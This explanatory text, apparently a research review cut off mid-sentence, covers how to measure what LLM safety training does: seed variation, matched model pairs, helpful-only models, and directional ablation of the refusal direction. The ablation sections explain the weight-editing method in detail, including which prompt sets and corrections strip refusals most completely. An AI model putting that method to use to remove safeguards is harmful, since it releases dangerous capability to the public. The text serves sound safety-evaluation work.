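Two training runs with identical data and settings still produce different models. The training seed sets random choices such as the order of the examples, and small changes early in training can grow. Sampling answers from a finished model adds a separate source of randomness. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that tests with one answer per prompt misclassify 7.6% of prompts. Collecting more answers per prompt reduces that error but not the variation between training runs.

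The variation between random seeds differs a lot from model to model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results for models fine-tuned five times on the same data with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a Llama model with about a billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. By contrast, *StepSafe* (2026) reports an unsafe rate of 28.0% for a 4-billion-parameter safety model, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points over three seeds. So testers have to measure the variation for the models they use.

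The largest set of repeated runs here comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 pretrained models of 1 billion parameters, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, to produce 150 models. Each of these answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

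The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%, though all three estimates are very uncertain. Using a single model to estimate the average for its pretraining data gave a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. When Chang and colleagues compared two sets of pretraining data using one model from each, the two ranked in the opposite order to their full averages 23.4% of the time.

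The two halves of a matched pair share a pretraining run, so only the post-training part of this error applies to them. If the 3.44 points divide in the same proportions as the variance, the post-training seed contributes a standard deviation of

σ = 3.44 · √(19 / (32 + 19)) ≈ 2.1 points.

With n training runs for each model in the pair, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ · √(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation across runs. That comes to about 3.0 points for one run each, 1.7 for three and 1.3 for five. A three-point safety effect from a single pair could easily be chance, but a 20-point effect could not.

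These figures are only a rough guide for other models. The automated judge also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, which a manual check corrected to 28%. All 150 models had safety training, so the experiment does not show how much models without it vary between seeds.

Giving both halves of the pair the same seed doesn't solve the problem. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models twice more from its original seed and gave the new models the same safety training. On a scale where 1 means that two models fail on exactly the same jailbreaks to the same degree, models from different runs of the same seed scored 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a single pretraining run. Tiny numerical differences between runs on the same kind of GPU were enough to make the models diverge. In a matched pair the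 data also differ, so the runs would diverge even without these numerical differences.

Claims about a particular attack need even more repetition than claims about an average. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the same in 67% of comparisons after a model was post-trained with a new seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. If safety data appears to protect one checkpoint against a jailbreak, the tester should repeat the experiment from a different checkpoint before claiming that the data protects models against it.

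Training more than two versions also helps. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), researchers trained versions of an image generator with 0%, 0.6%, 1.21% or 9.6% unsafe images. Under both training seeds, the rate of unsafe output rose with the share of unsafe images at every checkpoint from 50,000 training steps on. At 100,000 steps, the gap between the 0.6% and 1.21% versions was only 1.6 points, which would be weak evidence by itself but is more convincing as part of a consistent series.

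### OpenAI's controlled pair and production pair

OpenAI has published results from a matched and an unmatched pair of models side by side, so readers can see where the unmatched pair could mislead. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training a model to be safe.

Refusal training, the older method, teaches a model to judge the request and then comply or decline. The model's response then depends too much on the wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for igniting a material used in fireworks when the request sounded like an engineering problem, but refused to give the same details when the request sounded more suspicious.

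Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. In fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers an alternative. In reinforcement learning, each answer then earns the reward

r = h · s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that clearly breaks the policy has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but has a low h, so it earns little. The model does best by being as helpful as it can within the policy.

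For the controlled pair, OpenAI used a set-up like that of its o4-mini model. The two versions had the same architecture, pretraining data, non-safety post-training data and amount of safety training, and differed only in the safety-training method. The production pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. They also differ in architecture, data and general capability.

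Yuan and colleagues tested all four models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. An automated grader sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use (possibly harmful, depending on the detail) and malicious, and judged whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy. It rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4. Separately, three to five people who had not seen the policy compared the answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

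| | Controlled pair: refusal → safe-completion | Production pair: o3 → GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on dual-use prompts | Higher | 9 points higher |
| Safety on malicious prompts | About the same | 10 points higher |
| Helpfulness on malicious prompts | Over 1 point higher (scale of 1 to 4) | Higher |
| Safety on 620 prompts related to biological risk | About the same | Higher |
| Share of answers that people rated safe | 87% → 90% | 85% → 90% |
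| How often people found each model more helpful | 30% → 53% | 32% → 56% |

Unsafe answers also became less severe in both pairs. Of the unsafe answers to the biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's had moderate or high potential for harm. In the controlled pair, the human reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer answers from the safe-completion model than from the other model. They gave that rating to half as many answers from GPT-5 Thinking as from o3.

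The controlled pair suggests that changing the safety method is enough to make answers more helpful and failures milder. The production pair shows the same pattern in models that people use, so the finding probably isn't a quirk of the experimental set-up. But that pair does not show how much of GPT-5 Thinking's advantage comes from the safety method.

The results for malicious prompts show why the controlled pair was necessary. A tester comparing only o3 with GPT-5 Thinking might have attributed a 10-point gain in safety to safe-completion training. In the controlled pair, the overall gain was close to zero, and the safe-completion version was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with illicit acts. The 10-point gain may come from GPT-5 Thinking's other improvements. If safe-completion training suits stronger models, as Yuan and colleagues suggest, some of the gain could still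 be due to it. Separating these explanations would require a refusal-trained version of GPT-5 Thinking.

The controlled pair also has weaknesses. OpenAI compared only one trained model of each kind, and its error bars reflect variation between answers, not between training runs. The three-point difference in the human safety ratings is about what a change of seed alone could produce, by the rough calculation above. The helpfulness gain on malicious prompts is much larger, but the scale favours safe-completion. It gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice 2, so a model that learned to add advice will score higher even if users learn little from it. The human reviewers' preference for the safe-completion answers is better evidence, because they did not use that scale.

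Both versions had safety training, so the study measures

Y(safe-completion, z) − Y(refusal, z),

and neither term is Y(0, z). The similar results on malicious prompts mean that the two methods protect about equally well there. They say nothing about how much either method protects compared with no safety training, and a tester cannot use the refusal version as an unprotected baseline.

### The source of the answers can outweigh the safety data

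A detail that nobody thought of as part of the safety treatment can distort the comparison between paired models. Zhao and colleagues compared training answers written by the model itself with answers written by Claude to the same prompts, using three sizes of Qwen3. They repeated the comparison for a safety-only set, the mixed set and the general-only set. The unsafe rates, in percent, were as follows.

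| Model and source of answers | Safety only | Mixed | General only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, own | 18.7 | 17.2 | 26.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Claude | 8.0 | 17.2 | 37.3 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, own | 9.9 | 10.8 | 13.6 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Claude | 26.8 | 22.8 | 29.1 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, own | 9.2 | 12.6 | 11.6 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude | 7.0 | 10.5 | 20.4 | 12.6 |

For Qwen3-4B, changing the source of the answers raised the average unsafe rate from 11.4% to 26.2% and average utility from 63.7% to 69.0%. The safety examples had much smaller effects. Going from the general-only set to the mixed set lowered the unsafe rate by 2.8 points with the model's own answers and by 6.3 points with Claude's.

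A developer could easily write its safety examples with a large model and its general examples with a small one. Removing the safety examples would then also remove the large model's writing. In a 4-billion-parameter model, that side effect could be bigger than the effect the tester wanted to measure.

The averages for the other two sizes barely changed, but at 1.7 billion parameters two large effects cancelled out. Claude's answers lowered the unsafe rate by 10.7 points in the safety-only set and raised it by 11.0 points in the general-only set.

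Greater capability does not seem to explain the 4-billion result. Claude's answers made the model more useful, which could have made it better at answering harmful requests as well, but utility rose by a similar amount or more at the other two sizes without a comparable rise in the average unsafe rate. Chance may also play a part, since Zhao and colleagues did one run for each combination. With Claude's answers, Qwen3-4B was less safe after training on safety examples alone than after training on the mixed set, which is hard to explain otherwise. But the 4-billion model was at least 12 points less safe with Claude's answers in all three training sets, and seed variation alone is unlikely to produce that three times.

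The label "source" also covers the instructions each model received. For harmful requests, Zhao and colleagues told the Qwen models to refuse clearly and offer a legitimate alternative, but told Claude to refuse helpfully or give a carefully limited answer. Some of the difference may therefore come from the instructions. To find out, a tester would have to give all the models the same instructions and repeat the training.

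### Helpful-only models

In the reports they publish with new releases, called system cards, OpenAI and Anthropic have both described helpful-only models, which are not trained to refuse requests. The companies use these models mainly to test for dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. A model that refuses every question about viruses would fail a virology test even if it knew the answers.

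A helpful-only model is an attractive baseline because it can share the original model's architecture and pretraining and, unlike a pretrained checkpoint, gives usable answers. If the developer ran its normal post-training without the safety part, the helpful-only model and the original form a matched training pair.

The objection is that developers build these models to draw out dangerous capability, which may make them poor controls. Someone who wants to know the worst a model could do has reason to reward it for complying with harmful requests, give it extra training in the subject of the test, or pick the most capable of several versions. Each of these steps introduces a difference other than the absence of safety training.

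Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests, a twin trained without safety data does so for 40%, and a helpful-only model rewarded for compliance does so for 90%. Safety training lowered the unsafe rate by 35 percentage points, but comparing the original with the helpful-only model gives a difference of 85. The other 50 points come from training the helpful-only model to comply.

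How well a helpful-only model represents one without safety training depends on how the developer made it. If the developer trained refusals out of the finished model, the helpful-only version has had safety training and may keep some of its effects, as an ablated model may. A tester needs to know the starting checkpoint, the data and the rewards before treating the result as Y(0, z). A model built to comply is still a reasonable choice for measuring how much harm the safeguards prevent, because an attacker would also try to make the model comply.

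Outsiders seldom get to use helpful-only models. Releasing one would give the public a model that behaves in ways safety training is supposed to prevent, and a company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. A developer can let selected testers prompt such a model under an agreement. The testers can then compare answers, but they would need the weights to compare activations and the training records to check what else changed.

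### Cost and secret recipes

Fine-tuning a pair of small models takes little compute. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 9,000 examples in about 1 hour and 49 minutes on a workstation with four GPUs. At that speed, five runs for each of the two models would take about 18 hours in total. Testing each model on their full set of benchmarks took another hour or two, so evaluation could take about as long as training.

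Pretraining takes far more compute than post-training. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Three runs with safety data and three without would take about 90,000 hours. Outsiders therefore mostly start from a public checkpoint and vary only the post-training, so they cannot study safety work that the developer did earlier.

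Outsiders could not train a matched version of a commercial model even with more money, because they do not have its training recipe. Yoon and colleagues point out that when the safety data is secret, nobody can guarantee that a separately trained "unaligned" version differs from the released model only in that data.

A small pair can still show how a particular kind and amount of safety data affects a particular checkpoint. A single counterexample refutes a claim that safety data never has a given side effect. A pair can also make it more plausible that safety training caused a released model's behaviour, by showing that such training can produce that behaviour when little else changes. Yoon and colleagues use their Qwen3-8B pair only in this limited way and say that it does not show how much safety training degraded the released models.

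The size of an effect is much harder to generalize from one model to another. The Qwen3 models above belong to one family and had the same prompts and nearly the same training settings. Yet training on Claude's answers left the average unsafe rate unchanged at 1.7 billion parameters and more than doubled it at 4 billion, so a tester who had trained only the smaller model would have wrongly predicted no change in the larger one. A commercial model differs from a small public one in size, pretraining and safety data, so a 10-point effect in a pair of small models does not justify an estimate of 10 points for the commercial model.

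## Making a baseline from the model itself

A tester who has a model's weights but not its training recipe can make a self-ablated baseline. The usual method is directional ablation, which removes the refusal direction from the model's activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, and later studies mostly build on its procedure.

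### Finding and removing a direction

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. In Qwen3-4B the list has 2,560 numbers, which define a point in a 2,560-dimensional space. A direction in that space can correspond to a property of the text, such as its language or sentiment.

Arditi and colleagues estimated each model's refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, scaling the difference between the two average activations to length 1:

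r = (μ<sub>harmful</sub> − μ<sub>harmless</sub>) / ‖μ<sub>harmful</sub> − μ<sub>harmless</sub>‖.

To remove it from an activation h, the tester computes

h' = h − α r(rᵀh).

Here rᵀh is the component of h along r, and α sets how much of it to remove. Li and colleagues give the general form in their study of vulnerable code. Arditi and colleagues remove the whole component (α = 1).

An example with two dimensions shows the arithmetic. If h = (2, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), then

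rᵀh = 2 · 0.6 + 1 · 0.8 = 2,

h' = (2, 1) − 2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

The new activation has no component along r, because 0.8 · 0.6 − 0.6 · 0.8 = 0. With α = 0.5 the result would be (1.4, 0.2), whose component along r is 1, half its original value.

Taking the difference between the two averages at each layer and token position gives many candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best prevented refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. They chose it using prompts that were not in the final tests. This selection also screened out directions with obvious side effects, which is partly why the final edit is mild.

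On harmful requests from HarmBench, the ablation raised the rate of unsafe responses from below 10% to between 78% and 84% in three Qwen chat models. The rate rose much less in the Llama-2 models when they kept their default system prompt. Adding the direction instead increased refusals, even of harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

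Together these results are good evidence that refusals depend on something the direction encodes, but they don't show what it is. Arditi and colleagues note that the direction could represent harm or danger instead of refusal, or have no simple meaning. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites later work that found separate directions for harmfulness, at the end of the user's instruction, and for refusal, in the template tokens that follow it. A model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. An ablated model may be in a similar state, and would then differ from a model that never had safety training.

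### Building the edit into the weights

The tester can also make the edit permanent. Each matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

W' = (I − α r rᵀ)W,

where I is the identity matrix. In the example above, with α = 1, the matrix I − r rᵀ has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and multiplying it by (2, 1) gives (0.8, −0.6) again. The residual stream is the sum of everything that these matrices (and any bias terms) write to it. If none of them can write along r, the stream never has a component along r.

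Arditi and colleagues show that when α = 1, editing all of these matrices is equivalent to removing the direction from the activations at every layer and token. The equivalence does not hold for partial removal. With α = 0.5, editing the activations at two successive layers halves an early component twice, leaving a quarter of it, whereas editing the weights halves it once. Two baselines with the same α can therefore keep different amounts of the refusal component, so α alone doesn't fully describe a baseline.

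If the edit is made during inference, the tester can switch it on and off for each prompt, so both sets of answers come from the same loaded model and software. Edited weights run in ordinary software, but they are a complete copy of the model with weakened safeguards, which someone could pass on.

### How much each variant changes

Removing one direction is the smallest of several edits that testers use to suppress refusals.

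| Variant | What it changes | Can the tester switch it off? | New training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit during inference | One direction in the activations | Yes | None |
| Edited weights | One direction in the matrices that write to the residual stream | Only by reloading the original | None |
| Several directions | A subspace, in the activations or the weights | Depends on where the edit is | None |
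| Ablated heads or circuits | Everything that selected parts of the network contribute | Yes, if made during inference | None |
| Fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | Only by reloading the original | Yes |

To remove several directions, the tester replaces r with a matrix R whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, and computes h' = h − R Rᵀh. Testers do this because one direction may not capture the whole mechanism. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues argued in 2025 that refusal depends on "concept cones", which contain infinitely many directions that can each control it. But removing each additional direction also removes information that harmless answers may need. In the two-dimensional example, removing two perpendicular directions would leave (0, 0).

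Ablating a head or circuit is cruder in a different way. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between tokens, and a circuit is a set of components that work together. Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads in a small Qwen model that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction. Switching off those heads would also remove everything else they do, whereas directional ablation removes only the part of their output that lies along r.

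*SafeEvo* tested circuit ablation by setting about 7,700 to 10,400 selected entries to zero in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral. Refusals fell below 1% in all three models, and unsafe rates rose to between 88% and 91%. Some of this effect may not be specific to refusal, since zeroing an equally large random set of entries also cut Qwen's refusals from 61% to 23%.

### Why fine-tuning brings a new confound

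A tester can also make a version of the original model that doesn't refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The answers teach the model to comply, but it can also pick up their length, tone, language or level of expertise. In the notation used earlier, the tester wanted to change only s but has changed z as well.

Yoon and colleagues rejected a fine-tuned baseline for this reason when they compared languages. If the fine-tuning examples were better in English than in Thai, the baseline's English answers might improve more, and the researchers would wrongly attribute to safety training a difference that came from the new examples. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the source of the training answers sometimes mattered more than the safety data, which suggests that such an effect can be large.

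Directional ablation uses only prompts and calculates the new weights with a formula, so it has no training answers that could cause this problem. Yoon and colleagues say that it therefore leaves a model's knowledge and ability to follow instructions intact. The absence of training makes this more likely but does not guarantee it, because a direction can represent more than refusal, depending on the prompts used to compute the two averages.

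### The prompts decide what the ablation removes

Suppose that, in the two-dimensional example, the first coordinate represents refusal and the second represents chemistry. The harmful prompts average 3 higher than the harmless ones on refusal, but they also mention chemicals more often, so they average 4 higher on chemistry. The difference between the two averages is (3, 4), and scaling it to length 1 gives r = (0.6, 0.8), the direction used above.

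Ablation then turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6). The refusal coordinate falls from 2 to 0.8 instead of to zero, and the chemistry coordinate moves from 1 to −0.6. The baseline would therefore keep some safety behaviour and handle chemistry differently. If the prompts had differed only in refusal, r would have been (1, 0) and the result (0, 1), which removes refusal and leaves chemistry unchanged.

The usual prompt sets can lead to this kind of error. Arditi and colleagues took harmful instructions from four safety benchmarks and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The two groups differ in subject and wording as well as harmfulness, so the difference between their averages can include all three.

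Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, measured how much the choice of harmful prompts matters. They assembled 11 sets of prompts, most of which a model should decline, for reasons ranging from hate speech to missing information. The eleventh set contained harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. They estimated a direction from each set. Ten of the sets were compared with the same pool of harmless prompts, so differences among those ten directions came from the sets themselves.

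In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of the directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Joad and colleagues then removed each direction and counted how many prompts the model stopped refusing. The table gives some of the results as percentages of the prompts the model had previously refused.

| Prompts behind the direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
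|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Removing the direction from the mixture stopped four fifths of Gemma's refusals, but a tester who used only the general safety prompts might have concluded that the refusals hardly depend on any single direction. The mixture probably worked better because topics vary from set to set and partly cancel out in the average, leaving what the refusals have in common. The exact figures deserve some caution, because Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction made refusals of safety-related prompts collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% for Gemma.

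One way to reduce differences in source is to take all the prompts from one dataset and sort them by whether the model refused them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does this with the BeaverTails dataset, comparing prompts the model refused with prompts it answered. The resulting direction is based on the model's behaviour instead of the prompts' labels. But the refused prompts are probably more blatant or serious than the others, so the direction may still include severity.

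### Pairs that differ in one phrase

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, went further and built pairs of prompts that were identical except for one part. They studied abstention, which includes refusing harmful requests as well as declining to answer questions that are ambiguous or that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. For ambiguity, one pair asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that identifies the film. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real book, person or place with an invented one. For harm, they kept the frame of an instruction and swapped its harmful action and object for harmless ones.

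The researchers computed a direction for each reason from 64 such pairs. For comparison, they computed directions from independently collected prompts, as earlier work had done. They then added or subtracted each direction in Qwen3-4B and counted abstentions on 128 new pairs per reason. The directions from the matched pairs changed the abstention rate more for all three reasons, and had a visible effect even at low strength. Random directions had no clear effect.

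This is evidence that how the prompt sets are built matters, but it doesn't yet show that matched pairs make a better ablated baseline. The test prompts were built the same way as the matched pairs, which favoured the directions from those pairs. Itai and colleagues tested only two small models, and their judge checked whether the model abstained, not how good its answers were.

They also used steering instead of ablation. Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction to every activation, even one with no component along it. For example, the activation (0.8, −0.6) has no component along r = (0.6, 0.8), so ablation leaves it unchanged, but steering with −2r moves it to (−0.4, −2.2). A direction that works well for steering may therefore behave differently when a tester ablates it.

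The pairs control for sentence structure better than for topic, because swapping a harmful action for a harmless one usually changes the subject of the instruction too. But matching topics may not be a simple improvement. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (Petrov, 2026) found that, in one 2-billion-parameter model tested on ten prompts, removing the directions obtained with topic-matched baselines barely reduced refusals.

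Even carefully matched prompts may not isolate safety refusals from other refusals. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built prompt pairs from shared templates in 20 categories to compare refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals due to harm. Itai and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the directions for the two kinds of refusal share a large component. In their own experiments, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.19 at the most effective layers, compared with near zero for random directions. Removing the safety direction could therefore also make a model less likely to refuse questions it lacks the knowledge to answer.

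Testers should describe the prompt sets as part of the baseline, because "refusal-ablated Llama" could refer to several models that differ in how much safety behaviour they keep and what else they have lost.

### Measuring what the safeguards hold back

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of baseline to measure how much more dangerous an open model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. The toolkit, published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, removes the safeguards by ablation or fine-tuning and tests the model before and after.

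A direct test would need realistic requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, along with expert answers to mark against. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such benchmark and thought that publishing one could itself be a security risk. They instead multiply two separate measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

The toolkit measures accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves. The toolkit records the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer, so it gets one even if the model would have refused. Compliance is the share of a new set of 1,111 openly dangerous questions that the model answers. The safety gap is the stripped model's effective dangerous capability minus the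 original model's.

The researchers tested five Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. On the biology questions, accuracy in the Llama family rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and stripping the safeguards barely changed it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, although the 70-billion model complied more often. The stripped models complied with up to 95%. The product of accuracy and compliance stayed below 0.05 for most of the original models but rose with size for the stripped ones, so the gap between the two versions was wider for larger models. The Qwen family showed the same pattern.

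The gap can be wider for larger models even when safety training changed every model's behaviour equally. Suppose that stripping raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest Llama. The gap is 0.9 times the accuracy, which is about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. The whole increase comes from the larger model's higher accuracy. The gap measures how much capability the refusals hold back, which someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know. To measure how strongly safety training affects refusals, a tester should compare the compliance rates directly.

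The product can also be above zero for a model that knows nothing. A model that complied with every request and guessed at random on the four-choice questions would score 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues add that their measure may be too high if models answer openly dangerous questions less accurately than the harmless ones in WMDP.

The Llama models differed in release (3.1, 3.2 or 3.3) as well as size. The 70-billion-parameter model, which had unusually high compliance, was the only one from release 3.3. The ablation results stop at 70 billion parameters because the researchers' hardware could fit only a compressed version of the 405-billion-parameter model for fine-tuning.

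The toolkit's comparison of removal methods supports the case against a fine-tuned baseline. One set of models was fine-tuned on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and others were fine-tuned on harmless examples. Claude 3.5 Haiku typically rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points below the original models' answers, with smaller losses in larger models. The ablated models' answers were about as good as the originals'. The damage from fine-tuning did not show up in multiple-choice accuracy, so a tester relying on that measure would have thought the two methods preserved the model equally well.

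### Who can make this baseline

Directional ablation requires access to the model's weights, or at least to its activations while it runs. Anyone has this access to an open model that fits on their hardware. The computing cost is rarely an obstacle. Arditi and colleagues estimate less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. If a commercial model is available only through a website or programming interface, the developer can make the baseline, but an outside tester needs the developer to grant access to the model's internals.

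Some testers, including Li and colleagues, download an ablated model that someone else has published. This saves work, but the tester may not know which prompts determined the direction, which matrices the publisher edited or whether the publisher fine-tuned the model afterwards. An undocumented copy comes from the same family as the original but differs from it in partly unknown ways, which is the problem a self-ablated baseline was meant to solve.

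## Safety behaviour that remains after ablation

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests and would have given them to 80% without its safety training. A tester ablates the model, but its unsafe rate rises only to 60%. The tester then measures the effect of safety training as 50 percentage points instead of 70, and the 20-point difference is residual safety.

The tester can't add these points back, because nobody knows that the unsafe rate without safety training would be 80%, and the ablated model's answers don't show how many points are missing. The ablated model gives no harmful answer to 40 requests in 100. The model without safety training would also give none to 20 of those, perhaps because it picked up some refusals in pretraining, as many pretrained checkpoints do. An ablation that also removed those refusals could push the unsafe rate past 80% and make the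 safety training look more effective than it was. Otherwise, leftover safety behaviour makes the measured effect too small.

Residual safety can also reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose a second model has an unsafe rate of 10%, would have had a rate of 70% without safety training, and reaches 70% when ablated. Its measured effect is 60 points, compared with 50 for the model above, even though its safety training lowered the unsafe rate by less. This kind of test underestimates safety training that is hard to remove.

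### How the model was trained

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* counted refusals in ten models before and after ablation, for a total of 20 systems. Six of the models were versions of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, that differed in the safety data used for pretraining. The other four were released chat models. Each system answered 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-5 judged which answers were refusals.

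The safety data included web text filtered to keep only what classifiers rated safe, unsafe text rephrased as educational or cautionary material, text with metatags labelling it harmful or safe, and dialogues in which an assistant refused requests.

| Safety data in pretraining | Refusals of harmful prompts after ablation |
|---|---|
| None | Fell |
| Filtered text | Fell |
| Filtered and rephrased text | Fell a lot, from the highest level of the six |
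| Filtered and rephrased text, metatags | Changed little |
| Filtered and rephrased text, refusal dialogues | Fell less than without the dialogues |
| All four kinds | Changed least |

In the experiment, filtering and rephrasing text gave little protection against ablation on their own, and adding metatags or refusal dialogues made the refusals harder to remove. The researchers conclude that training only on refusals is the most fragile approach, but they didn't test this directly, since none of the six versions had refusal dialogues without filtered and rephrased text.

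A tester who used ablation to rank these recipes by effectiveness would get the order badly wrong. The version trained on all four kinds of data refused most harmful prompts both before and after ablation, so the difference was small and its safety training would appear to do almost nothing.

The study has no error bars, and with 50 harmful prompts, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The ablation method may also be flawed. As described, the researchers subtracted the average harmful activation from the harmful activations and the average harmless activation from the harmless ones, then took the direction of greatest remaining variation. That subtraction would remove the difference between the two averages, which Arditi and colleagues used as the refusal direction. If the code did the same, the edit may have missed the refusal mechanism in some models. Qwen3-14B,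 for example, lost no refusals, which could reflect its training or an edit that targeted the wrong direction.

Ablation can also remove refusals unevenly across kinds of harm. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) ablated 24 models in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, and refusals fell by an average of 22.3 points for misinformation but only 8.2 for copyright.

### How the tester made the edit

Two ablations of the same model can leave very different amounts of safety behaviour. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared older and newer releases from several model families. For each model and method, Young ran an automated search over 100 settings and kept the one that left the fewest refusals while staying within a limit on how far it changed the first token of harmless answers. Young then used WildGuard, an automatic judge, to count refusals on 972 harmful prompts that the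 search had not used. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that the newer models refused.

| Model | Original | Lowest of four methods | Highest of four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 14.0 | 74.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3 | 0.6 | 90.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1 | 10.8 | 68.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6 | 4.0 | 28.5 |

One edit of Gemma-4-31B failed completely and left the refusal rate slightly above the original's. Another edit removed nearly all of the model's refusals, so a tester who had only the failed edit might wrongly conclude that they don't depend on anything ablation can remove. Refusal rates can also fall below the lowest figures, since a publicly released ablation of Qwen3.8-27B refused only 1.4% of the same prompts.

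The architecture explains part of the remainder. Editing the matrices that write to the residual stream normally keeps the refusal direction out of it. But the Gemma and OLMo models in this comparison rescale each coordinate of a layer's output before adding it to the stream. Take the direction r = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example and an output of (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. If the rescaling doubles the second coordinate, the output becomes (0.8, −1.2), and its component along r is

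0.6 · 0.8 − 0.8 · 1.2 = −0.48.

Part of the ablated direction returns after the edit. When Young corrected one method for this, refusals fell by a further 3.1 to 19.9 points in all four affected models, though two of the models also lost a good deal of capability.

Repeating the same method also changes the result. For one pair of smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B, Young ran every search twice with different random seeds. The refusal rate changed between runs by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. With a method that fits the edit by numerical optimisation, the newer model kept 14.2 points more refusal than the older one in the first runs (18.9% against 4.7%), but the difference was 0.0 in the second runs. The seed may not be the only cause, because the second search on the newer model also used a smaller batch size after running out of memory.

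From these repeats Young estimates a standard deviation of 9.2 points for a single ablation, or 7.2 without the three pairs of runs that differed in batch size. A comparison between two ablated models includes this variation twice, so its standard deviation is

9.2 · √2 ≈ 13 points.

A gap of less than about 26 points between two models, each ablated once, is therefore weak evidence that their safety training differs. Comparing an original model with its own ablated version is less uncertain, because only one of the two has been edited. These figures come from ten repeats on two small models, and nobody knows how well they apply to larger ones.

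### When behaviour and activations disagree

Many safety diagnostics measure a model's activations instead of its answers. An ablated model can appear to have lost its safeguards on one kind of measure but kept them on the other.

Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, tested a tool that looks for signs of safety training inside a model. It runs 16 harmful prompts and 16 harmless ones with similar wording. One pair asks how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. The tool finds the direction between the two average activations and computes, along that direction,

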